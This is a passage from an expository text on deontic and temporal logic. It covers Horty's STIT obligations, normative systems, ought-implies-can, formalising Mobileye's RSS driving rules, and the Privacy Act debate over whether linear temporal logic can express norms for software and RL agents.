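A simpler approach than dominance is to keep SDL's obligation operator and apply it to statements about agency. "Mia ought to return the car" becomes "It ought to be that Mia sees to it that the car is back". In a tree with values, a statement ought to be the case at a moment if it is true on all the best histories through that moment. This approach distinguishes Mia's duties from somebody else's.

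Horty objects with the example of a bet, which Bartha (2002) describes in a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. Someone has five dollars and may stake them on the toss of a coin. In the three possible histories, the person gambles and ends with ten dollars, gambles and ends with nothing, or declines and keeps the five. The person gambles and wins on the best history, so it ought to be that the person gambles. Adding agency gives the same result, because on that history the person also sees to it that he or she gambles. Yet most people would see no obligation to take the bet. Bartha finds it doubly strange that the conclusion follows whatever the probabilities are, since the winning history would still be the best even if the coin came up in the gambler's favour once in a million tosses.

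Under dominance the obligation disappears. Gambling leads to ten dollars or nothing and declining leads to five, so neither action dominates the other. Both are optimal, and the person has no obligation to choose either one. For this reason, Horty argued in an earlier paper, *Agency and obligation* (1996), that dominance gives a better account of what an agent ought to do than an operator for what ought to be.

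Bartha notices a flaw in the example. Horty's models give each history one value, which all the agents share. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as the gambler's, one person's gain cancels the other's loss, so all three histories are equally good and nothing favours gambling. He suggests replacing the bet with an example that does not depend on whose interests count, a decision to allow or ban research that might bring either cheap energy for everyone or a nuclear disaster. The best history requires allowing the research, so it ought to be that somebody allows it, but no agent has an obligation to run the risk.

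The two kinds of "ought" also differ when the agent cannot guarantee a good result. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum, an athlete called Albert can either do his best or make a half-hearted effort. Doing his best leads to a medal (worth 8) or to a good performance without one (worth 5), while a half-hearted effort is worth 2. It ought to be that Albert wins the medal, since he wins it on the best history. He ought to do his best, but he has no obligation to see to it that he wins, because no action of his guarantees a win.

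### Forbidden transitions

We can also separate "can" from "should" without assigning any values, by marking some steps as forbidden. In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) start from a transition system in which each arrow is labelled with the agent that causes it. A normative system is any set of forbidden arrows that leaves every state with at least one permitted arrow, so that an agent can always go on without breaking a rule.

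Suppose that a solid line in the two-state lane system forbids the arrow from the right lane (R) to the left lane (L). The full system shows what can happen, and EF *left* is true in it. Deleting the forbidden arrow gives the compliant system, which shows what happens if the car obeys the rules. In the compliant system, AG ¬*left* ("the car is never in the left lane") is true. The car's actual behavior is one path through the full system, and that path may cross the line.

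Here, "should" gets its meaning from the deletion of paths, which the previous section used to show that LTL cannot express "can". Ågotnes and colleagues use a theorem about two parts of CTL that allow "not" only in front of atomic propositions. A formula whose only quantifier is A ("on every path") remains true when we delete arrows, and one whose only quantifier is E ("on some path") remains true when we add them. So whatever the car cannot avoid in the full system, it also cannot avoid in the compliant one. Because of the norms, further formulas with A, such as AG ¬*left*, are true of the compliant system but not of the full one.

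Each arrow belongs to an agent, so we can also delete the forbidden arrows of some agents and leave those of the others. Ågotnes and colleagues describe four people at a conference who take turns to use one printer, two scanners and three computers. Person *a* needs the printer and a computer, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a computer, and *d* only a scanner. Under a norm, anyone who has all the equipment they need must release it on their next turn. The aim is for each person to repeatedly have everything they need at once.

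The norm works if everybody obeys it, but not if only *a* and *b* do, because *c* and *d* can then each take a scanner and keep it forever, and *b* never gets one. It works if *c* or *d* also obeys, because one scanner then keeps coming back. Neither *a* nor *b* can be left out, since either could keep the only printer. These claims describe what happens when some agents do what they should and others are limited only by what they can do. In general, deciding whether a given group's compliance is enough is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known that works in every case.

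For one agent at a single moment, the two ways of representing "should" are interchangeable. Given a ranking, we can forbid every action that is not optimal. Given a list of forbidden actions, we can assign 0 to each history in them and 1 to every other history, so that the permitted actions are exactly the optimal ones. But a designer can add a ban on overtaking to a normative system without deciding how bad overtaking is, whereas a ranking requires a value for every history. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, a ranking also determines which of several bad options is the least bad.

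A value is assigned to a whole history, so it can depend on how events turn out, whereas the ban applies to a single arrow. A rule such as "overtake at most once" therefore requires separate states for a car that has already overtaken and one that has not.

### What the ought operator costs

An optimal action need not be better than all the others, so an agent can have several. It then ought to ensure only what all of them guarantee, which may be very little. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an example in which two of an agent's three actions are optimal, and conclude that the agent has no obligations. It still has trivial ones, since every action guarantees "it rains or it does not rain", but none that would guide its choice.

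A small change in the values can cause this. Suppose stopping safely behind the van (h₃) in the van example is worth 9 instead of 5. Changing lanes is worth 10 or 8, so it no longer dominates braking, which is now worth 9 or 3. Both actions are optimal, and the car is no longer obligated to get into the left lane. This would be true even if braking on that road almost always ended in a slide. The car still ought not to squeeze past the van, because both optimal actions avoid that.

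Ties between optimal actions also make it hard to coordinate. In an exercise from Ruhr University Bochum, Rick and Morty are planning a party, and each can invite guest A, guest B or nobody. The result is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they invite the same one, 1 if only one of them invites anybody and 0 if neither does. Inviting A and inviting B are both optimal for each of them, so each ought to invite A or B. If both invite A, they meet their individual obligations but not their obligation as a group to invite both guests.

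If an agent has finitely many actions, its obligations never conflict, because at least one action is optimal and no action can guarantee both A and not-A. Because an optimal action exists, the agent can also ensure whatever it ought to ensure, so "ought" implies "can" in this logic. Suppose Mia has promised to return the car by noon and has also promised to be at a neighbour's bedside at noon, and that the two outcomes are equally good. In Horty's logic she has a single duty to do one or the other, rather than two duties of which she must break one, so she breaks no obligation by doing either. Normative systems also exclude conflicts, because every state must keep at least one permitted arrow. If two sets of rules each leave an agent a way to comply but together leave none, their union does not count as a normative system.

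With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal one. For example, a donor who can give any finite sum, where more is always better, has no best action. "Every optimal action guarantees A" is then true for any A, because there are no optimal actions to be counterexamples. Horty's general definition, as Bartha states it, doesn't mention optimal actions. It says, roughly, that an agent ought to ensure A if every action that fails to guarantee A is dominated by one that does. The two definitions agree when there are finitely many actions. Under the general definition, the donor ought to give at least a thousand dollars but has no obligation to bring about a contradiction.

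A third problem is that every side effect of the optimal actions becomes obligatory. If the car wears down the lane marking whenever it changes lanes, it ought to see to it that the marking is worn down. It even ought to see to it that the van has broken down. We could exclude the obligation about the van by requiring, as the deliberative operator does, that the result be avoidable. Wearing down the marking would still be obligatory, because the car could have avoided it by stopping.

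Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find a practical case of this in the RSS rule that right-of-way is given, not taken. They first write the rule as an obligation on each car to ensure that it does not proceed without right-of-way from all the others, or equivalently, that either it does not proceed or all the others give way. They then prove that if an agent ought to ensure "A or B" and A is false on every available history, it ought to ensure B. So if a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, it ought to ensure that all the others give way. They reject this version because the car has no control over the others. They propose instead that each car ought to ensure that, at all times, if it has not been granted right-of-way, it does not proceed. But "if not granted, then not proceeding" is equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so the same proof applies, and the sliding car ought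 to ensure that it has been granted right-of-way.

Bartha mainly criticizes the assumption that each history has the same value for every agent, because a logic with this assumption cannot represent conflicts between one agent's interest and the common good. He suggests letting the values differ between agents, and allowing some histories to be neither better nor worse than others.

### Obligations that agents can change

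Most of these costs do not depend on values. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, published in October of that year, drop the value function and mark some of each agent's available actions as allowed. At least one action is always allowed. An agent i ought to ensure φ, written O_iφ, when φ is true on every history in its allowed actions. The other operators include [i]φ for "i sees to it that φ", ◇φ for "φ is true on some history that is still open", and the "next" and "until" of LTL. Ability is then ◇[i]φ. Four of the axioms govern obligation:

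- □φ → O_iφ: whatever is inevitable is obligatory;
- O_iφ → ¬O_i¬φ: an agent's obligations do not conflict;
- O_iφ → O_i[i]φ: if i ought to ensure φ, it ought to ensure that it sees to it that φ;
- O_iφ → □O_iφ: an agent's present obligations are the same on every history that is still open.

The first two axioms lead again to the case of the broken-down van and the exclusion of dilemmas. Side effects also remain obligatory, because φ can be anything that all the allowed actions guarantee. The fourth axiom generalizes the result in the last row of the table from the car to every model.

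Rong and Ding's logic can also express an agent's ability to change what agents should do. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished having a duty from having the power to change duties. By the fourth axiom, no agent can change anyone's present obligations, but an agent may be able to change obligations at the next moment. Rong and Ding write this ability as ◇[a]Xφ, where φ describes the new obligations. If *b* offers to sell a phone to *a*, then *a* can accept, so that at the next moment *a* ought to pay and *b* ought to hand over the phone. Before accepting, *a* has the power to create these obligations, but neither exists yet. The "until" operator expresses duties without a fixed end, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid.

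They admit two weaknesses in the formula for power. Choosing the next moment rather than the one after it is somewhat arbitrary. Also, ◇ stands for physical possibility, whereas Hohfeld insisted that the legal power to bring about a change differs from the physical power to perform the act that brings it about.

Their main technical result is that the axioms and rules are sound and complete, so we can derive exactly the formulas that are true in every model. The logic is also decidable, which means a program can in principle determine whether any given formula has a model. They prove a bound on the memory this takes that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though they regard it as very rough.

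Rong and Ding also acknowledge that they don't explain why some actions are allowed and others forbidden, or how norms persist from one moment to the next. Horty's value function can be used to explain why actions are allowed or forbidden, if somebody has chosen the right values. To account for how norms persist, Rong and Ding suggest that a model with several agents may need explicit tokens for rights, which an agent keeps by default and can transfer to another agent.

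## Does "should" imply "can"?

A logic with separate operators for "ought" and "can" can express "if the agent ought to, it can", but whether this formula is true depends on how a model connects the two operators. Suppose "ought" depends on which histories are acceptable and "can" on which actions are available, with no link between the two. On the morning the engine fails, Mia's car is back by noon on every acceptable history but on none of the histories still open, so she ought to return it by noon but cannot. If we allow only models in which the acceptable histories are among the open ones, she no longer has that duty, because the car is late on every open history.

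### What "can" might mean

People who accept the principle also disagree about the meaning of "can". Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, collect ten versions from the philosophical literature and write each as a formula of stit logic. The paper first appeared in a conference volume edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021), *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. In the formulas below, O_iφ means that φ ought to be the case for agent i, which leaves open whether i must bring φ about. As before, ◇φ means that φ is true on some open history, and [i]φ that i sees to it that φ. Five of the ten readings are enough to show where people disagree:

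| What i ought to do must be | Formula | A duty this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| consistent with i's other duties | O_iφ → ¬O_i¬φ | Attending a meeting that one also ought to stay away from |
| possible | O_iφ → ◇φ | Returning the car when the engine is dead and no help is near |
| within i's power | O_iφ → ◇[i]φ | Reaching the left lane on the busy road, where another driver can block the car |
| violable | O_iφ → ◇¬φ | Seeing to it that the van has broken down, when it already has |
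| under i's control | O_iφ → ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | Avoiding a collision, for a car that can prevent one but cannot force one |

Each duty in the last column meets the conditions in all the rows above its own. The left lane on the busy road is reachable, for example, but the car cannot guarantee getting there. Anyone who accepts that duties must be within the agent's power must also accept that they are possible and consistent. Van Berkel and Lyon call this kind of commitment an endorsement principle.

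A duty can be violable even if the agent cannot fulfil it. For example, van Berkel and Lyon point out that an agent with a duty to create a lunar eclipse could easily violate it. Philosophers therefore usually require ability as well as violability. The control reading requires more, and van Berkel and Lyon suggest that it may be too strong. The last row of the table supports them, since it would be odd to excuse a car from the duty to avoid collisions because the other drivers could always swerve.

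They also distinguish a duty that might go unmet because of something else, as when a gust of wind shuts a window that ought to be open, from a duty that the agent can refrain from fulfilling. The formula for the second is O_iφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ. In stit logic, though, the two conditions are equivalent. If φ is false on some open history, the action that contains this history does not guarantee φ, so by taking that action the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that φ.

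The violability formula cannot hold for every φ in this kind of logic, because tautologies are always obligatory and nobody can make one false. Van Berkel and Lyon respond by defining a "deliberative" obligation as one that is also violable, O_iφ ∧ ◇¬φ. For the control reading, they define a stronger version, which requires that the agent can ensure the violation. The violability reading then holds by definition, and so does one part of the control reading, that the agent can violate the duty. The other part, that the agent can fulfil it, holds only in logics that already satisfy the ability reading. Van Berkel and Lyon concede that the solution may seem ad hoc.

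Some philosophers think the principle is too strong. E. J. Lemmon rejected even the consistency reading, because he thought that moral dilemmas exist. Jaakko Hintikka suggested that the principle is only an ideal. One version that van Berkel and Lyon formalise in this spirit is O_iφ → O_i◇[i]φ, which means that an agent ought to be able to do what it ought to do. This formula holds for the man who has gambled away the ten dollars he owes if he still ought to pay and also ought to be able to. Van Berkel and Lyon find that neither this version nor the ability reading implies the other.

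### Why the principle holds in stit logic

Horty's logic satisfies the ability reading. Suppose that an agent α has finitely many actions and ought to see to it that A. The proof that α can do so has three steps:

1. At least one of α's actions is optimal. To find one, start with any action and move to a strictly better one whenever there is one. "Strictly better" is transitive, so we never return to an action we have left. Since there are finitely many actions, we eventually reach one that no other action improves on.
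2. Because α ought to see to it that A, every optimal action guarantees A, including the one we have just found.
3. That action is available to α, so α can ensure A.

The proof uses the values only in its first step. The same proof works in Rong and Ding's logic, where at least one action is always allowed. It also extends to the donor who can give any finite sum and has no best action, if we use Horty's general definition of "ought". If the donor ought to ensure A, then any action that does not guarantee A is dominated by one that does, so some available action guarantees A.

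The proof depends on Horty's definition of "ought", which ranks only the actions available to the agent at the moment. Under this definition, an agent ought to bring about a result only if at least one of those actions guarantees it. Someone who believes that the gambler still owes the ten dollars will reject the definition, and the proof does not defend it.

In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove the principle for Expected Act Utilitarianism, a logic for Markov decision processes in which the optimal actions are those with the highest expected value. In the notation of the previous section, the formula is ⊙[α cstit: A] → ∃[α cstit: A]. Without the ∃, which stands for "some available action", the formula would mean that an agent does everything it ought to do, so nobody could break an obligation. The proof confirms the reading with ∃, because it shows that at least one available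 action guarantees A.

They then use the principle to prove that two agents never have conflicting duties. Suppose a defence lawyer ought to ensure that her client goes free and the prosecutor ought to ensure that he does not. By the principle, each can do so. But stit theory assumes that any action of one agent can occur together with any action of another, so on some history the client would both go free and not go free, which is impossible. The lawyers can still each have a duty to argue their side well, because each can do so whatever the other does.

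### Safety rules that a car cannot always obey

The principle also affects how we formalise traffic rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of the six rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's proposal for self-driving cars. They left out the other two as too vague. One covers areas with limited visibility, and the other goes from "can" to "must", requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. They derived their results from their own formulas, not from road tests. Mobileye stated RSS using equations of motion, so a different formalisation might have different consequences.

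One of the rules is not to hit anyone from behind. Let *crash* be "the car hits the car ahead". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider two formulas:

- the plain rule, ⊙[α cstit: ¬*crash*], under which the car ought to see to it that there is no crash;
- the refraining rule, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: *crash*]], under which it ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure a crash.

In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas objected that the car cannot meet the plain rule once a crash is unavoidable. They saw little value in obligations that persist when nobody can meet them, because engineers cannot design a controller for them. They preferred the refraining rule, which they said removes the obligation automatically in that case. In their 2021 journal version, the plain rule instead stops holding when a crash is inevitable, while the refraining rule still holds and the car meets it trivially.

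The later description is correct for Horty's logic. If every open history contains a crash, the car cannot guarantee that there is no crash, and since "ought" implies "can", it has no duty to do so. The car also cannot *deliberately* ensure the crash, because the deliberative operator requires an open history without one. Every action therefore satisfies the refraining rule. The 2020 description would be correct if only rules that can be violated counted as obligations, as with van Berkel and Lyon's deliberative operator. The refraining rule would then no longer apply, because the car could not break it.

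Ordinary traffic is a bigger problem for these rules than unavoidable crashes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) observe that over a long period, it is unlikely that any action now can guarantee that the car never hits anyone, and they conclude that the car will keep trivially violating the plain rule. But if no action guarantees the absence of a crash, the plain rule is not in force, so the car cannot violate it, even in the situations the rule was written for. The refraining rule still applies, but it is very weak, because any action that leaves open a history without a crash satisfies it, even if a crash is almost certain. To require the car to keep the risk low, we need obligations with probability thresholds.

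### Who has to give way?

Another RSS rule is that right-of-way is given, not taken. Let *proceed* be "the car drives through the junction" and *yield* be "all the other cars give way to it". The first formula for the rule, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas rejected because of the sliding car, is then equivalent to ⊙[α cstit: ¬*proceed* ∨ *yield*]. The theorem behind the rejection is:

⊙[α cstit: A ∨ B] ∧ ∀¬A → ⊙[α cstit: B]

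The 2020 paper omits the proof for lack of space, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give it in the 2021 version. If α ought to ensure "A or B", then "A or B" is true on every history in every optimal action. If A is also false on every open history, then B must be true on every history in every optimal action, which is what it means to say that α ought to ensure B. For the sliding car, A is ¬*proceed* and B is *yield*.

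The theorem assumes that the rule is in force, so it does not show that a sliding car ever has a duty to make the others give way. The car has that duty only if it can make them give way, and normally whether they do is up to them. In that case the car has no such duty, and the theorem implies that the rule is not in force during the slide either. If sounding the horn were certain to make the others yield, a duty to sound it would be reasonable.

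A designer could still cause the problem by requiring the rule to hold at every moment. In any model with a sliding car, either the other cars would give way anyway or the sliding car would be able to make them give way, which would misrepresent most junctions.

Each car has a duty not to proceed unless it has right-of-way. In their repaired version, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a duty on all the cars as a group to see to it that one of them has right-of-way. Without this second duty, the cars could all obey by waiting forever. It makes sense to give it to the group, because the cars can ensure the result together even when none of them can do so alone.

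The theorem still applies to the duty on each car, but a refraining rule would avoid the problem. If the car ought only to refrain from deliberately taking the right-of-way, a sliding car complies whatever the others do. But this rule has the same weakness as before, because a car that drives into the junction and relies on the others to brake also complies.

### Escaping a duty by becoming unable to fulfil it

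If inability cancels a duty, an agent might get rid of its duties by making itself unable to fulfil them. The man who owes ten dollars tonight could bet the money on a coin toss. If he loses, nothing he can do at midnight will pay the debt, so in Horty's logic he no longer has a duty to pay it.

The natural reply is to assess the duty earlier, when he still had a choice. Suppose that at six o'clock he meets his creditor with the ten dollars in his pocket. Paying at once is worth 10. If he bets instead, he either wins and pays later, which is worth 8, or loses and never pays, which is worth 0. Paying at once is the only optimal action, so at six he ought to see to it that he pays the debt by midnight. If he bets and loses, he has broken that duty, and his inability to pay at midnight does not change this.

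A result in the 2021 paper supports this reply for duties that concern the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to ensure that φ is true at the next moment, and acts optimally now, then at the next moment it ought to ensure φ. So the agent can lose such a duty only by taking a suboptimal action. Taking a suboptimal action breaks a duty, because the agent ought to do whatever all its optimal actions guarantee, and they all guarantee that it acts optimally.

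The reply works less well when fulfilling the duty takes more than one step. Suppose the creditor arrives only at midnight. At six the man can keep the money or bet it, but neither action guarantees payment, because even if he keeps the money he may later refuse to hand it over. He therefore has no duty at six to see to it that he pays. Let histories on which he pays be worth 10 and all others 0. Keeping the money and betting it can each lead to either value, so neither action dominates the other. Both are therefore optimal, and he is free to bet. If he loses, he has no duty to pay at midnight either, and he has avoided paying without breaking an obligation.

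To avoid this result, we have to assess whole plans. Keeping the money and then paying guarantees payment, even though keeping the money alone does not. Strategic obligations, which depend on the agent's best plan, can therefore require him to keep the money.

For the car, the reply also depends on how we write the rule. Suppose a car can either keep its distance from the car ahead or close the gap. Keeping its distance guarantees that it does not hit the car ahead and is worth 10. Closing the gap is worth 9 if the driver ahead does not brake and 0 if she brakes and the cars collide. Keeping its distance is the only optimal action, so the plain rule applies and the car breaks it by closing the gap, even if the crash later becomes unavoidable.

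The same car never breaks the refraining rule, even though it hits the car ahead. When it closes the gap, it does not ensure a crash, because the driver ahead might not brake. Once she brakes, the crash is unavoidable, so the car cannot deliberately ensure it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a test engineer should examine how an inevitable crash came about, but they treat this as a separate debugging task. To give the car a duty to avoid getting into such situations, the designer has to add another rule.

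## Can obligations be written in linear temporal logic after all?

Engineers often write LTL formulas that look like rules, such as G(*red* → *stop*) for a car at traffic lights. If LTL cannot express "should", these formulas either represent rules in some other sense or don't represent them at all. Computer scientists have used a fictional privacy law to argue about which is true.

### The Privacy Act

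Researchers studying software agents and business procedures had commonly written both a plan and the relevant laws in temporal logic, then counted the plan as compliant if the two sets of formulas were consistent. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) accepted that temporal logic can describe the plan but doubted that it can represent the laws.

His test case is an invented Privacy Act, whose structure he took from Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

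1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Anyone who collects personal information illegally is excused if they destroy it before looking at it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

The Act treats personal and medical information as separate categories. Suppose a company without a court order collects both, notices its mistake, and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses it for collecting the personal information but does not give it permission to do so. Because the company never had that permission, it broke the law under section 3 by collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed. He adds that only a court ruling on a law with the same structure would properly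 settle the matter.

To translate the Act, he needs LTL counterparts for "forbidden" and "permitted". A prohibition applies at every moment while it is in force, so he writes "A is forbidden" as G¬A. Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA. He admits that this is an odd way to write a permission, but sees no better one in LTL.

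A direct translation fails for two reasons. If there is a court order, the general prohibition G¬A and the permission FA contradict each other, so he makes the prohibition apply only when there is no order. Section 2 is harder to translate because it applies only when somebody has violated the prohibition. In LTL the violation would be G¬A ∧ A, a contradiction, so Section 2 could never apply. He therefore defines a new connective, ⊗, for duties that compensate for a violation. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a path if φ is always true, or if φ is false at some point and ψ is true then or later.

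Let *order* mean that a court order is in force, *personal* and *medical* that the company collects information of that kind, and *destroy* that it destroys the personal information unread. His final translation is:

- N1: ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*)
- N2: *order* → F *personal*
- N3: G ¬*personal* → G ¬*medical*
- N4: F *personal* → F *medical*

N1 combines the prohibition in section 1 with the excuse in section 2, and N2 is the exception for court orders. N3 and N4 are meant to express section 3. Under them, if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information, and if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

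Now consider the company's actual conduct. There is never a court order. At time t₁ the company collects both kinds of information, at t₂ it destroys the personal information, and it does nothing relevant before or afterwards. At t₁ all four formulas are true:

- N1 is true because *personal* is true at t₁ and *destroy* at t₂.
- N2 is true because there is no court order.
- N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes G ¬*personal* false.
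- N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of information.

They are also true at every later time, when the company collects nothing. By this test the company has complied with the Privacy Act, although the lawyers agree that it has not.

### Sorting the runs

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the mistake is in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so N2 and N4 have the wrong meaning. N3 has a different problem. Once the company has collected any personal information, G ¬*personal* is false and N3 places no restriction on medical information, so the test fails to detect the company's offence.

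They do not look for better translations of "forbidden" and "permitted". They write formulas that sort runs, or paths, according to whether the company obeys the Act:

- **Fully compliant:** G(*order* ∨ (¬*personal* ∧ ¬*medical*)). At every moment there is a court order or the company collects nothing.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬*order* ∧ *personal*) ∧ G((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → F *destroy*) ∧ G(¬*order* → ¬*medical*). The company illegally collects personal information at least once, compensates every time, and never illegally collects medical information.
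- **Violating:** F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬F *destroy*))). At some point the company illegally collects medical information, or illegally collects personal information without ever compensating.

Each run belongs to exactly one of these classes. If a run is not violating, the company never illegally collects medical information, and it compensates for every illegal collection of personal information. The run is then weakly compliant if it contains at least one illegal collection of personal information, and fully compliant if it contains none.

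For the company's conduct, the formula for violating runs is true and the formula for weakly compliant runs is false, because at t₁ there is no court order and *medical* is true. These results match the lawyers' conclusion.

Three other runs show that the fault in N1–N4 is more general. Governatori mentions in a footnote that N3 and N4 together make F *personal* and F *medical* equivalent, and calls this harmless for his purposes. It is harmless for showing that the translation fails, but it means that anyone who collects only one kind of information violates the translated norms. Anyone who has a court order and does not use it also violates N2.

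| What the company does | Verdict under the Act | N1–N4 | Formulas that sort runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no order, collects both kinds, destroys the personal information | violation | satisfied | violating |
| Has no order, collects only personal information, destroys it | excused | not satisfied | weakly compliant |
| Always has an order, collects nothing | compliant | not satisfied | fully compliant |
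| Has no order, collects nothing | compliant | satisfied | fully compliant |

The new formulas still simplify the Act. F *destroy* sets no deadline, so the company could keep the information for any length of time before destroying it. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would have a time limit. They also suggest ¬*read* U *destroyed* as a better formula for the excuse, meaning that nobody reads the information until somebody has destroyed it. Both changes are easy to make in LTL.

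### What the formulas leave out

Governatori partly anticipated this reply. He concedes that his example shows only that one way of using LTL fails, and that somebody could work out which paths break no norm and write formulas to fit them. But he considers this useless because people would first have to work out which norms apply at which times, which is the reasoning the logic was supposed to be used for. He also says that checking a system against formulas derived from its own paths always succeeds and provides no information.

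The complaint about empty checks does not apply to the formulas above, because they come from the text of the Act rather than from a particular company's behaviour. Any company's procedures can therefore fail them.

His complaint about the reasoning is stronger. Section 3 makes the rule on medical information depend on whether the company has permission to collect personal information. The formulas mention only the court order, because somebody has already worked out that a court order is the only source of this permission. If parliament amended section 1 so that a person's consent also permitted collecting personal information, section 3 would need no amendment, since it covers any permission that section 1 grants. But in the LTL version, somebody would have to notice that the rule on medical information had changed too, and replace *order* with *order* ∨ *consent* there as well. The formulas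 are correct for the old Act, but they do not record why one rule depends on the other.

Governatori points out that the Privacy Act paradox also arises in Standard Deontic Logic, so the example does not show that deontic logic does better than linear temporal logic. In Standard Deontic Logic, an act is permissible if it occurs in at least one acceptable world. Since the law excuses a company that destroys the information, we might count the world in which it does so as acceptable. But the company collects personal information in that world, so collecting it is permissible, and by section 3 so is collecting medical information. We could avoid this by accepting only worlds without violations, but then we could not distinguish a company with an excuse from one without. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission by a single legal state has a similar problem.

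### Meaning "obligatory" and matching compliance

Both sides were right, but about different tasks. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) distinguishes explicit from implicit representations of norms. An explicit representation is an LTL operator that means "it is obligatory that". An implicit representation is an LTL formula that is true on exactly the paths where nobody violates the norm. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) traces the disagreement to this difference, since one side wanted to express norms as rules and the other wanted to specify the behaviour that complies with them.

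Neufeld and colleagues argue that an explicit representation is impossible. They write O(p|q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory". A state violates this obligation if q is true there and p is not, and a path complies if it contains no violating state. Suppose that LTL had a formula O(p, q) that means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the paths that comply with O(p|q). Their proof that there is no such formula has four steps:

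1. Take an obligation O(p|q) that at least one path σ complies with. It would be strange to impose only obligations that nobody could comply with. Since σ complies, O(p, q) is true of σ.
2. Because O(p, q) means "p is obligatory when q", its negation ¬O(p, q) means "p is not obligatory when q". This is a permission not to bring about p.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, because it demands nothing. So σ complies with this permission too.
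4. Since σ complies with the permission, ¬O(p, q) is true of σ. But O(p, q) is also true of σ, which is a contradiction.

The original supposition matches truth with compliance only for obligations, but the last step, step 4, applies this match to the negation of an obligation. Without this extension, there is no contradiction. For example, suppose the lights must be off whenever a room is empty. The formula G(*empty* → ¬*on*) is true of exactly the paths that comply with this obligation. Its negation, F(*empty* ∧ *on*), means that at some point the lights are on in an empty room. This negation is false on a path where the lights are always off, even though the path complies with a permission to leave them on.

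We can defend the extension by appealing to meaning. If a formula means that the lights must be off, its negation must mean that they may be on. G(*empty* → ¬*on*) fails this test because its negation means that a violation actually occurs. Anyone who wants an operator that expresses norms in general, and wants truth to match compliance for every norm, must then accept step 4.

With this stronger assumption the proof is valid, but it uses none of the temporal operators, only the fact that a formula and its negation cannot both be true. The same reasoning therefore applies to Standard Deontic Logic, whose ought operator does not match compliance either. On the morning Mia stays on the sofa, it is true that the car ought to be back by noon, but she does not comply. Neufeld and colleagues remark that compliance differs from truth, because a path can comply with an obligation and with the opposite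 permission, each considered separately, even though the two cannot both be true.

The theorem thus rules out an LTL formula that means "obligatory" and is true only where people comply. It leaves open whether LTL has a formula with the same meaning that can be true on a path where somebody breaks the obligation, as a good ought operator should be. We need the value-swap argument to rule out that formula too. In that argument, the parcel van's duty changes while every path and label stays the same.

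### Formulas that pick out compliant paths

Implicit representation is much easier. Neufeld and colleagues call a formula a compliance specification if it is true of exactly the paths that violate no norm in a given set. For the single obligation O(p|q), the compliance specification is G(q → p), "always, if q then p". This formula is true of any path on which p holds whenever q does, even if nobody has a duty to bring p about, so it does not mean that p is obligatory when q.

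We can write a norm's exceptions into its conditions. Suppose p is always obligatory, except that an agent has explicit permission to omit it when q is true. This becomes the single obligation O(p|¬q), with the specification G(¬q → p). We can resolve conflicts between norms in a similar way. If p is obligatory when q is true, not-p is obligatory when r is true, and the first norm has priority, we restrict the second to cases where r is true and q is false. The result is G(q → p) ∧ G((r ∧ ¬q) → ¬p).

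Some sets of norms have no compliance specification. Suppose a guard must sign in at every second step and may choose whether to sign in at the steps between. No LTL formula over the proposition *sign* is true on exactly the paths where he obeys, because LTL cannot count steps in this way. If a designer adds a proposition *due*, true at every second step, the formula G(*due* → *sign*) is enough. As with the Privacy Act, whoever chooses the labels then encodes part of the norm.

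For larger sets of norms, Neufeld and colleagues use a program that checks every combination of labels with a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions and override one another. If the prover derives that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case, the program marks the combination as bad. The compliance specification then requires the agent never to enter a state with a bad combination.

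In an example from Neufeld, one rule is that people should save electricity when a room is empty, and another is that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. With the labels *on* and *empty*, there are four combinations:

| Labels | Is saving electricity obligatory? | Is electricity saved? | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | yes | no |
| *empty* | yes | yes | no |
| *on* | no | no | no |
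| *on* and *empty* | yes | no | yes |

The program's output is G¬(*on* ∧ *empty*). This formula classifies every path correctly, but it contains no reference to electricity or the duty to save it. If the building later gets solar panels and the owner drops the duty, a reader could not tell from the formula alone that there is a reason to change it.

The program partly answers the complaint that people have to do the reasoning themselves. They still have to supply the norms, but they no longer have to work out which situations violate them. However, the theorem prover does this in a deontic logic, and only the result is written in LTL. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every new label. Twenty labels give more than a million, although the program needs to go through them only once, before the agent's training begins.

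### Adding a label for violations

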